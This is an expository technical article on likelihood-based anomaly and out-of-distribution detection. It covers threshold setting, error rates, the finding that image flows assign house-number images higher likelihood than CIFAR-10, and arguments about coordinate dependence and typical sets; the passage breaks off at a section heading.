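# Likelihood-based anomaly scores for flagging unusual and adversarial inputs, and how their thresholds are set

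## How a density estimate is used to flag an input

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ markedly from what is normal for a data source. Banks use it on card payments, factories on machine readings, and developers of machine-learning systems on the inputs to a trained model, since a model often errs on inputs unlike its training data. Examples of anomalies are usually scarce, and new anomalies may look nothing like them. Most detectors therefore learn from normal data alone and flag inputs that depart far from it (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, 2020). A likelihood-based detector represents what is normal as a probability density, a function that is high where normal inputs are common and low where they are rare, and it flags an input when the density there is low.

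Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and treating an input as novel when its density fell below a threshold. He intended this as a safeguard for neural networks in industry, where companies hesitated to rely on a network because it was hard to show that its outputs would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error. He tried the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the normal states of a system and used it to pick out epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

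A classifier's own confidence cannot replace a density estimate, as a case in Bishop's *Neural Networks* (1995) shows. In this case, the inputs of two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is a linear function of the input x. If the curves are centred at 1 and −1 with variance 1, and the classes are equally common, then a = 2x. At x = 10 the classifier gives class 1 a probability within about two billionths of certainty, yet the density of inputs there is roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The confidence is high because the classifier only compares the classes with each other, even though neither is a plausible source of the input.

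### From density to score

Formally, a density is a function p(x) whose integral over a region gives the probability that an input falls there. Its value at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1. Text is simpler, because it consists of discrete tokens (words or fragments of words), and a language model can give each sequence of them an outright probability. The logarithm of the density, or for text of the probability, that a fitted model gives to an input is the input's log-likelihood. Reversing its sign gives the anomaly score:

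s(x) = −log p(x)

Inputs that look more unusual get higher scores. Taking the logarithm turns long products into sums without affecting detection, which depends only on the order of the scores. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores perform equally well on every possible pair of normal and anomalous sources exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

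The true density of the data is rarely known, so p(x) must be estimated. The simplest estimator is a fitted Gaussian, which needs only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training data. Its score, up to a constant, is ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which is half the squared distance from the mean, measured in units of the data's spread. A mixture of several Gaussians can fit data with more than one cluster.

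A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, often a Gaussian, on every training point and averages the bumps. The estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, because narrow bumps leave the training points as isolated spikes and wide ones blur the normal region into its surroundings. The method often fails in very high dimensions, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) note in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists.

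A normalizing flow copes with larger inputs. It is an invertible neural network f that maps data to simple noise z = f(x), usually standard Gaussian, and the change-of-variables formula then gives an exact density for any input:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the noise value that x maps to. The second corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. An autoregressive model instead predicts the parts of an input in order, each from those before it, so p(x) is the product of p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all parts i. Its anomaly score is a sum with one term for each pixel, DNA base or token. Language models that write text one token at a time are autoregressive.

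Developers commonly train flows and autoregressive models by minimizing the average of −log p(x), the anomaly score, over the training set. Duarte and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible, unconstrained model trained this way would put all its probability on the training examples. Real models stop well short of that, but their scores still tend to be lower on training data than on new normal data. A threshold computed from training scores would therefore be too low and raise too many alarms, so developers set it using the scores of a calibration set, which consists of normal inputs held out from training.

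### The threshold and the error rates

The detector flags an input x if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold t. One way to set t is to use the (1 − a) quantile of the scores on normal inputs, where a is the false alarm rate the operator will tolerate. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a = 1%, t is just below the ten highest scores. Because the sample is finite, t has sampling error. The operator can instead compute t from the fitted density. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) proves that the alarm rate then cannot exceed a, but only for inputs that follow the fitted density.

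For any a, infinitely many regions hold a share 1 − a of the normal data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) illustrates this with several regions that each hold 95% of the same bell curve. Thresholding the density picks the region with the smallest volume, but anomalies may not fall outside it.

The rule's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs it flags, and its detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of anomalous or adversarial inputs it flags. Lowering t never reduces either rate, and how far to lower it depends on the application. Ruff and colleagues suggest tolerating more false alarms where a missed anomaly is costly, as in medical diagnosis, and fewer where data arrive in bulk. With bulk data, even a low FPR can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service receives a million inputs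 a day, 100 of them anomalous, and its detector has an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 92%. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms and 92 true ones a day.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible t. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Because the AUROC needs no threshold, it is convenient for comparing scores, but it can also overstate how useful a detector is, since most of the curve lies at FPRs that no operator would accept.

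Papers on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a source other than the one the model was trained on, often report the "FPR at 95% TPR". This figure is easy to misread because the papers usually count the *normal* inputs as the positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defined it that way, *In or Out?* (2023) explicitly gives the same definition, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it. The detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and the reported figure is the share of anomalies that it also accepts. In the terms defined above, the FPR is fixed at 5% and the reported figure is one minus the detection rate, so a figure of 40% means that the detector missed 40% of the anomalies.

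### A worked example

Suppose normal inputs are single numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution whose density is known exactly. The score is s(x) = ½ log(2π) + x²/2, or about 0.919 + x²/2. For a = 1%, the rule flags inputs with scores above about 4.24, which are those more than 2.576 from zero.

If the anomalies come from N(4, 1), a bell curve with the same width as the normal data but centred at 4, about 92% of them land beyond 2.576 and are flagged. If they come instead from N(0, 0.01), which has the same centre as the normal data and a tenth of its standard deviation, the detector never catches one, because an anomaly would have to fall nearly 26 of its own standard deviations from its mean to be flagged. These anomalies sit at the peak of the normal density, so they get the lowest anomaly scores, and the AUROC is 0.06, far below chance. A person looking at a batch of them would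 notice at once that something was off because they are all nearly identical, but the score is computed from one input at a time and can't reflect that similarity.

D'Alimonte and Cornford (2007), in *Outlier detection with partial information*, found a milder form of the problem in simulations. They fitted a Gaussian to data from a known background process, flagged inputs at a 10% level, and mixed in data from another process. When the two processes differed strongly, the detector estimated the background's share of the data correctly. As the processes grew more alike, it overestimated that share. They concluded that data that are not novel under a distribution need not come from it.

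### When low density is the right thing to flag

Suppose the anomalies have their own density, q(x). Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all rules with a given FPR, the rule that flags the inputs with the largest likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x), has the highest detection rate. Flagging a small region around x adds false alarms in proportion to p(x) and detections in proportion to q(x), so the operator should start with the regions that give the most detections per false alarm and stop when the FPR reaches the limit a.

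A rule based on p(x) alone agrees with the Neyman-Pearson rule if q(x) is constant, that is, if anomalies are spread uniformly over a bounded input space, because the ratio q(x)/p(x) is then largest where p(x) is smallest. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) reaches the same result using p-values. Ruff and colleagues describe uniform anomalies as a default assumption that several well-known methods make implicitly. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) use a looser version of the idea in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, where they characterize anomalies as data that are "not concentrated".

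The argument holds whenever q(x)/p(x) ranks inputs in the reverse order of p(x), so q does not have to be uniform. A Gaussian with the same mean as the normal data but twice the standard deviation also meets this condition. The table covers five kinds of anomaly for the standard normal example, each at an FPR of 1%. Its third column gives the detection rate of the Neyman-Pearson rule, which requires knowing q.

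| Source of the anomalies | Detection rate, low-density rule | Detection rate, best possible rule | AUROC, low-density rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −10 and 10 | 74% | 74% | 0.92 |
| N(0, 4), same centre and twice as wide | 20% | 20% | 0.70 |
| N(4, 1), shifted | 92% | 95% | 0.995 |
| N(0, 0.01), same centre and a tenth as wide | 0% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Standard normal with all minus signs removed | 1% | 2% | 0.50 |

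When anomalies follow the wide bell curve, the low-density rule is optimal but still misses four in five of them. When they follow the shifted one, the rule is slightly inefficient, because half its false alarms come from the left tail, where anomalies almost never fall.

The last row illustrates a general result from *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021). Removing the minus signs changes the distribution of inputs drastically but leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, because x and −x have the same density. The detection rate therefore equals the FPR at every threshold. Zhang and colleagues proved that essentially any score of single inputs, whether or not it uses a density, has blind spots of this kind. The Neyman-Pearson lemma does not solve this problem, because it applies only when the alternative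 is fully specified, so somebody has to specify which anomalies matter. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) stresses this limitation for searches in particle physics where nobody knows what the new signal looks like.

The uniformity assumption looks poor for images. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that ranking inputs by density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier trained to tell normal data from uniform noise. Uniform noise looks like television static, and a classifier trained to separate photographs of certain objects from static learns little about photographs of other objects. They offer this as one reason why density scores do badly on images. Some models even assign higher likelihoods to a different dataset than to their own training data, which breaks Bishop's method, according to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using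 Typicality* (2019).

### Unusual, harmful and deceptive inputs

The score measures how unusual an input is under one model of normal data, not how harmful it is, and many unusual inputs are harmless. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a traveller who checks e-mail from a hotel computer abroad and gets a warning that someone is trying to log in to the account. Some anomalies are welcome, such as a cancer patient who survives far longer than expected. Harmful inputs can also look ordinary, as when a thief spends modest sums at the victim's usual shops.

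Some evidence links low density to classifier error. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a density to the features a classifier extracts, instead of to the raw inputs, and found that the classifier's errors tended to occur where that density was low. They tested the resulting detector on ordinary test-set mistakes, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately made to cause a model to err or misbehave. One score may well respond to all three, but for different reasons. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, and no one has designed it to look normal or abnormal. A typical adversarial image is a normal photograph with changes too small for a person to see. Whether those changes lower its density depends on the estimator and the features it uses.

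The Neyman-Pearson lemma assumes that q(x) is given in advance. An adaptive attacker, who knows of the detector and shapes inputs to pass it, violates this assumption by choosing q(x) after the defender has chosen p(x) and t. The attacker can then look for harmful inputs in the region that the detector accepts. In the one-dimensional example, any harmful input between −2.576 and 2.576 would pass the detector.

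## House numbers that score as more likely than the training photographs

In 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues at DeepMind tried Bishop's method on modern image models, and it failed unexpectedly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they trained a normalizing flow on photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to score pictures of house numbers. The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the photographs, even the ones in the training set.

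The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as dogs, horses and trucks. The house numbers came from SVHN (Street View House Numbers). Images in both sets have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so one model can score either set. The flow was a smaller version of Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) that could be trained on a single graphics processor. It modelled CIFAR-10 nearly as well as the original, at 3.46 bits per dimension against 3.35.

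### The scores

Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. It is also roughly the number of bits per value that a compression program built on the model would need, where an uncompressed value takes 8. Nalisnick and colleagues reported these averages for two flows:

| Flow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Unseen dataset | Constant image | Random pixels |
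|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

The flow assigned SVHN images a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 test images, by 1.075 bits per dimension. Over an image's 3,072 values, that is about 3,300 bits, or a density ratio of about 2³³⁰⁰. Overfitting had a much smaller effect, since the flow's training images scored only about 240 bits higher than its test images. The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few unusual images did not cause SVHN's higher scores.

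The second row shows the same experiment with greyscale images of 784 pixels. The flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, assigned the handwritten digits of MNIST a higher log-likelihood than the clothing, by about 880 bits per image.

The problem disappeared when Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the training and test datasets. A flow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST, as Bishop's method requires. The SVHN flow averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 flow averaged only about 0.33 bits per dimension more on the same images, although its training data contained no house numbers.

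The reversal also appeared with other datasets and models. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CelebA images. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN by a wide margin and to CIFAR-10 by a modest one. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal on both pairs in the table with a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and gives only a lower bound on the image's likelihood.

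Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. They reported this in the first version of the paper that became *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018). At about the same time, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reported the same effect in PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN.

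The effect persists in newer models. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, confirmed it for flows and for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and found that SVHN still had lower negative log-likelihoods than CIFAR-10. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the reversal as the reason generative models do worse than discriminative models at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

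The Fashion-MNIST result is less robust. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) used a different kind of flow on images enlarged to 32 × 32 pixels and got an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting MNIST, well above chance. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, their AUROC was 0.026, which means a random house number almost always scored as more likely than a random photograph.

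### How a flow computes a density

In the change-of-variables formula, the log-likelihood is the sum of a noise term, log p_Z(f(x)), and a volume term, log |det ∂f/∂x|. The volume term is needed because a mapping moves probability without creating or destroying it. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain this with a tiny neighbourhood of a point, which must hold the same probability before and after the mapping. If f stretches the neighbourhood of x, the same probability occupies less room around x than around f(x), so the density at x is higher. In one dimension, if f(x) = 2x, then p(x) = 2 p_Z(2x), and the volume term is log 2, or one bit. These bits add up across dimensions, so a flow that stretched space by a factor of two in all 3,072 directions around an image would add 3,072 bits to the image's log-likelihood,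 nearly as much as the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

For a general mapping, the determinant of a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix would be expensive to compute for every image. Kingma and Dhariwal therefore built Glow from a series of simple steps with cheap determinants. The most important is the affine coupling layer, which works as follows:

1. The layer splits its input into two halves, x_a and x_b.
2. A neural network reads x_b and outputs a scale s and a shift t for each value in x_a.
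3. The layer replaces x_a with s·x_a + t and copies x_b unchanged.

The step is easy to undo because it leaves x_b unchanged, so s and t can be recomputed from it. The step's matrix of derivatives is triangular, so its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Before each coupling layer, a "1×1 convolution" multiplies the channels at every pixel position by a learned matrix, which mixes them so that later layers do not always transform the same half. The convolution's contribution to the volume term depends only on the learned weights and is the same for every image, while the coupling layer's contribution varies because s depends on the image.

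### Which term favoured the house numbers

Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two terms separately for the CIFAR-10 flow. The noise term was mostly suitable for detection, with slightly lower values for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. The volume term was clearly higher for SVHN, which more than outweighed the difference in the noise term.

That made the volume term the most obvious possible cause. Training also rewards a flow for making this term large, which makes f sensitive to small changes in the image, whereas developers of other neural networks often penalize such sensitivity. To test whether the volume term was responsible, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift x_a but do not scale it. Every s is then 1 and contributes nothing to the volume term, which leaves only the 1×1 convolutions. Their contribution is the same for every image, so the volume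 term of this "constant-volume" flow cannot favour any dataset.

SVHN still got higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images, so the volume term can't be the only cause. The PixelCNN result also supports this conclusion, since that model does not use the change-of-variables formula.

When the volume term is fixed and the noise is Gaussian, the log-likelihood depends only on how far f(x) lies from the origin. The constant-volume flow must therefore have mapped house numbers closer to the origin, on average, than photographs. In the ordinary Glow, the noise term was slightly higher for the photographs. Both flows scored house numbers as more likely, but because of different terms, so the cause may lie in the images themselves.

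### The second-order approximation

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for a condition under which one dataset gets a higher average log-likelihood than another. Let p be the fitted density, p\* the true distribution of the training images and q the distribution of the unseen images. The quantity of interest is the gap

G = E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)]

where E denotes an average over the distribution in the subscript. The reversal occurs when G is positive. The first step is to approximate log p near some point x₀ by a quadratic function:

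log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of log p at x₀, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Averaging this over each distribution and subtracting cancels the constant and leaves

G ≈ gᵀ(μ_q − μ_p\*) + ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p\*)]

where μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix around x₀, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the two datasets have the same mean, the first term vanishes, and the gap is half the trace of the curvature times the difference in covariances:

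G ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p\*)]

The worked example in the previous section is a one-dimensional case. The log-density of a standard normal has curvature −1 everywhere, so anomalies with the same centre and a variance of 0.01 give G = ½ × (−1) × (0.01 − 1) = 0.495. Because G is positive, the anomalies get the higher average log-likelihood. The formula is exact here because a Gaussian log-density is quadratic.

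For the constant-volume flow, the volume term is the same everywhere and has no curvature. All of H then comes from the noise term, which up to a constant is −‖f(x)‖²/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. Nalisnick and colleagues made two simplifications here. They took the derivatives of f from the 1×1 convolutions alone, on the grounds that a shift has derivative one, and they treated the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores correlations between pixels. The curvature for colour channel c is then −α_c²/σ², where α_c depends only on the convolution weights (it is a product, over the convolutions, of sums of weights). The gap becomes

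G ≈ −(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_q,c − V_p\*,c)

where V is the variance of the pixel values in channel c, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. The measured variances were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Inserting them gives

G ≈ (1/2σ²)(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The weights appear only as squares, so this cannot be negative whatever their values. It could be zero only in degenerate cases, such as noise of infinite variance. More training changes the size of the gap but not its sign, and the same holds if the noise follows another distribution with a log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upwards), such as a logistic or Laplace distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. They did not specify the α's, so the formula predicts the direction of the gap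 but not its size in bits.

The formula also accounts for the asymmetry, because swapping the training and test datasets flips the sign of every variance difference. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets compared, which is consistent with the finding that a flow trained on ImageNet assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN and CIFAR-10 images than to ImageNet images, with SVHN highest.

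### Grey images, blank images and an ensemble

If low variance raises likelihood, reducing an image's contrast should raise it too. Nalisnick and colleagues moved all pixel values towards 128, the middle of the scale, and the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images increased. A grey image with every value at exactly 128 scored 0.589 bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. That is about 1,800 bits for the whole image, compared with about 10,600 for an average test photograph, so the grey image was far more likely under this flow than a typical photograph. Random pixels, at 15.773 bits per dimension, were far less likely than the photographs.

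They also trained five Glows from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods. Ensembles of this kind had made classifiers less overconfident on unusual inputs, but here the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 stayed almost the same. The approximation would lead one to expect this, at least for constant-volume flows, because G has the same sign for every member. (WAIC, the score that Choi and colleagues propose, also uses five models but subtracts a penalty for disagreement among them, and it does much better.)

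Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the lower bits per dimension throughout training.

### How far to trust the approximation

Nalisnick and colleagues called the expansion crude. It is accurate only near x₀, while real images lie far from the average image. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) point out that it amounts to treating the model as a single Gaussian, which they consider a poor description of data that fall into clusters, such as shoes and trousers. The assumption of equal means is also approximate, since the average values of SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ by up to 38 on a scale of 0 to 255.

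Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested a noise distribution with more than one peak, which the argument about log-concave densities does not cover. They trained Glow on the trousers and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, once with ordinary Gaussian noise and once with a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each type of clothing. With the mixture, the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, and the reversal became much milder. The choice of noise distribution can therefore matter a great deal, even though switching between single-peaked distributions should not.

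The diagonal covariances are probably the weakest assumption, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. If correlations were included and f were still treated as linear, the sign would be guaranteed for all weights only if SVHN varied less than CIFAR-10 in every direction of pixel space, including directions such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels. The three channel variances do not measure variation in those directions.

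An experiment by Kim and Yoon suggests that such directions matter a lot. They added faint random noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. With less noise the detector failed as usual, but once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the AUROC was close to 1. Noise of that size adds only about 0.1 to each of the SVHN variances above, so under the formula the gap should shrink by 1 or 2%, yet the ranking reversed completely. Kim and Yoon used an ordinary Glow and not a constant-volume one, so the comparison is not exact, but overall pixel variance seems to explain only a small part of the effect. The noise destroys the smoothness of the image. Kim and Yoon attribute the effect to entropy, one of several explanations that go beyond the variance argument.

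Nalisnick and colleagues similarly suspected that their models captured low-level statistics instead of what the images show. Ding and colleagues add some evidence for this. When they trained their diffusion model on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier rather than pixels, likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN much better.

### What happens to a 5% threshold

Suppose an operator wants to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier and sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of held-out CIFAR-10 images. The false-positive rate will be close to 5%, as intended. The problem is the detection rate, which the operator can't measure on the calibration set because it contains only normal images.

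Published AUROCs give an upper bound on the share of house numbers this detector could catch. The detection rate never falls as the FPR rises, so the area under the ROC curve must be at least 0.95 times the detection rate at an FPR of 5%. Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 7.5% for a single Glow, so the detector would catch at most 7.9% of SVHN. For Kim and Yoon's flow the bound is 2.7%, which is lower than the 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs the detector would flag.

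Lowering the threshold doesn't rescue it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a PixelCNN++ detector set to catch 95% of SVHN would also flag 98.8% of CIFAR-10. (They count anomalies as the positives, so their "FPR at 95% TPR" has its literal meaning.)

A developer could easily miss the problem by testing only on anomalies that the model detects well. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the Glow model that scored 7.5% on SVHN scored 100% on two kinds of random noise and 93.8% on shrunken ImageNet photographs. The perfect score on noise is unsurprising given Bitterwolf and colleagues' result about classifiers trained against uniform noise.

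The operator also can't just reverse the rule and flag the images with the highest densities. That would catch most house numbers, but it would let random noise through. It would also fail when the model is trained on house numbers and the anomalies are CIFAR-10 images, which Kim and Yoon's flow detects with an AUROC of 0.997 under the original rule. The right direction depends on where the anomalies come from, which the operator doesn't know in advance. Tests based on the typical set, the region where nearly all samples of a distribution fall, avoid this choice by flagging densities that are either too low or too high.

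## A density known exactly that still fails to rank anomalies

The house-number result leaves open whether a better density estimate would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the true density of the normal data can rank anomalies wrongly, because a density depends on the coordinates chosen to record the data. Their argument does not depend on neural networks or images, and the standard normal example is enough to follow it.

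### The same data in other coordinates

In that example, normal inputs are single numbers x from a standard normal distribution, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags those more than 2.576 from zero. Suppose the operator stores each input as u = Φ(x) instead, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function, the probability that a normal input falls below x. This loses no information, since every x has its own u and the operator can always convert back. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of the stored value is the old density divided by the slope of the map:

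p_U(u) = p(x) / |du/dx|

The slope of a cumulative distribution function is the density, so p_U(u) = p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Inputs at x = 0 and x = 10 now get the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the anomalies are. The same method works in many dimensions if the operator transforms the first coordinate by its cumulative distribution function and each later one by its distribution function given the earlier ones. This spreads the data evenly over a cube.

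Other maps reverse the order of the densities. For example, z = sin²(πu/2) also runs from 0 to 1 but changes slowly near both ends, so it packs the extreme inputs together. The density of z is 2/(π sin(πu)), which is 0.64 at x = 0, 40.5 at x = 2.576, and higher still further out. The low-density rule therefore flags the inputs closest to zero and ranks x = 10 as more normal than any of them.

| Stored value | Inputs flagged at an FPR of 1% | Detection rate, N(4, 1) | Detection rate, N(0, 0.01) |
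|---|---|---|---|
| x | More than 2.576 from zero | 92% | 0% |
| u | A random 1%, since all scores tie | 1% | 1% |
| z | Within 0.0125 of zero | 0.0003% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is the highest detection rate that any rule can reach against those narrow anomalies at this FPR, because dividing p(x) by the slope of the map gives a likelihood ratio with the slope as the anomalies' density. A low-density rule is optimal against anomalies spread uniformly in whatever coordinates the operator uses, so an operator who picks the coordinates also picks which anomalies to look for, usually without noticing.

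Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give the data points almost any density values. For any continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive number, the map f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt has slope p(x)/s(x), so the new density at f(x) is s(x). For data with many dimensions, transforming one coordinate this way is enough.

Requiring the mapped data to follow a particular distribution does not help either. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is a continuous invertible map that swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. It works roughly by rotating a small region half a turn about the midpoint between them, with the rotation fading to zero at the region's edge. A developer who trains a network to map normal images to a standard Gaussian therefore has no guarantee about which images end up near its centre.

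They also built a case with ordinary colour values. Nearly all of the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black shades fill a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than the white ones, so both have a density of about 10⁻³, while the dark grey has 10⁻⁴. A density rule flags only the dark grey pixels, though a person would pick out the white ones. The rule's choice is defensible because dark grey is rarer here, but a person sees dark grey as nearly black, and the density at a point doesn't measure that similarity.

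### What the invariance principle does and does not imply

These examples count against density only if the way the data is stored shouldn't matter. Le Lan and Dinh state as a principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detection method's results should not change under any continuous invertible change of representation. They argue that being anomalous is a property of the object, not of the file that describes it. A perfect classifier would give a photograph the same label whether it received raw pixels or an encrypted copy, and they think an anomaly detector should be equally consistent.

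If the principle holds, knowing p(x) exactly is not enough to determine which inputs are anomalous. That also requires a justified choice of coordinates or a second density for comparison. A ratio of two densities satisfies the principle because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor, which cancels.

The principle is open to challenge, though. An engineer who records temperature in degrees may have good reason to think that equal differences matter about equally, and a detector that relies on this is using real knowledge. The theorems also show only that bad coordinates exist, not that pixels are among them. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input features to defeat a detector, but point out that camera settings and downsampling transform images in ways not chosen with anomaly detection in mind.

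The argument does not carry over directly to text, because relabelling the tokens cannot change the probability of a sequence. Other choices, such as how to split words into tokens, can change it.

A more serious limit concerns inputs that the normal source could never produce. Zhang and colleagues observe that a density of zero stays zero under any invertible map, so a perfect density would catch such inputs in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any Gaussian noise to the images, however slight, makes every density positive everywhere, and they doubt intuitions about which sets of images are disjoint. Whether house numbers have zero density under the true source of CIFAR-10 photographs also matters for most of the rival explanations.

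### The typical set of a Gaussian

According to one of these explanations, anomalies can have a high density under the true distribution because a point of high density may lie in a region that almost no sample reaches. Consider a standard normal distribution with 3,072 independent coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values. The anomaly score of a point x is

s(x) = 1536 log(2π) + ‖x‖²/2

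in nats, the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms. The squared norm ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normals, each with mean 1 and variance 2. Samples therefore have squared norms near 3,072, give or take √6144 ≈ 78, and lie in a thin shell about 55 from the origin.

The origin has a squared norm of zero, so it scores 1,536 nats lower than the average sample, while the samples' own scores have a standard deviation of only 39 nats. A detector with an FPR of 1% flags squared norms above about 3,257, so it never flags the origin. Yet the chance of drawing a sample with even half the usual squared norm is below 1 in 10¹²⁸. The density is highest at the centre, but the volume available at radius r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, so almost all of the probability lies in the shell, which is this distribution's typical set.

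*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* proposed that image models behave the same way. The flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but nobody had seen the flow generate one. Likewise, the CIFAR-10 model generated nothing that looked like a house number.

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels and got an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting SVHN, so the reversal evidently does not need a deep network. But a Gaussian cannot account for the reversal's full size. Whatever its covariance, a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian has a peak log density only 1,536 nats above the average for its samples, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues measured a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN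 and CIFAR-10.

The theory is also less applicable to images than to Gaussians. Wang and colleagues know of proofs that log-densities concentrate around their mean only for log-concave distributions and for certain sequences with stable statistics over time, and natural images fit neither case.

The typical set also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the operator describes each point by its distance from the origin and its direction, the density of the distance is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹e^(−r²/2), which peaks at about 55 and is zero at the origin. The low-density rule would then flag the origin. In the coordinates that make all densities equal, every input counts as typical, so a typicality test cannot flag any of them.

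### Overlapping supports or estimation error

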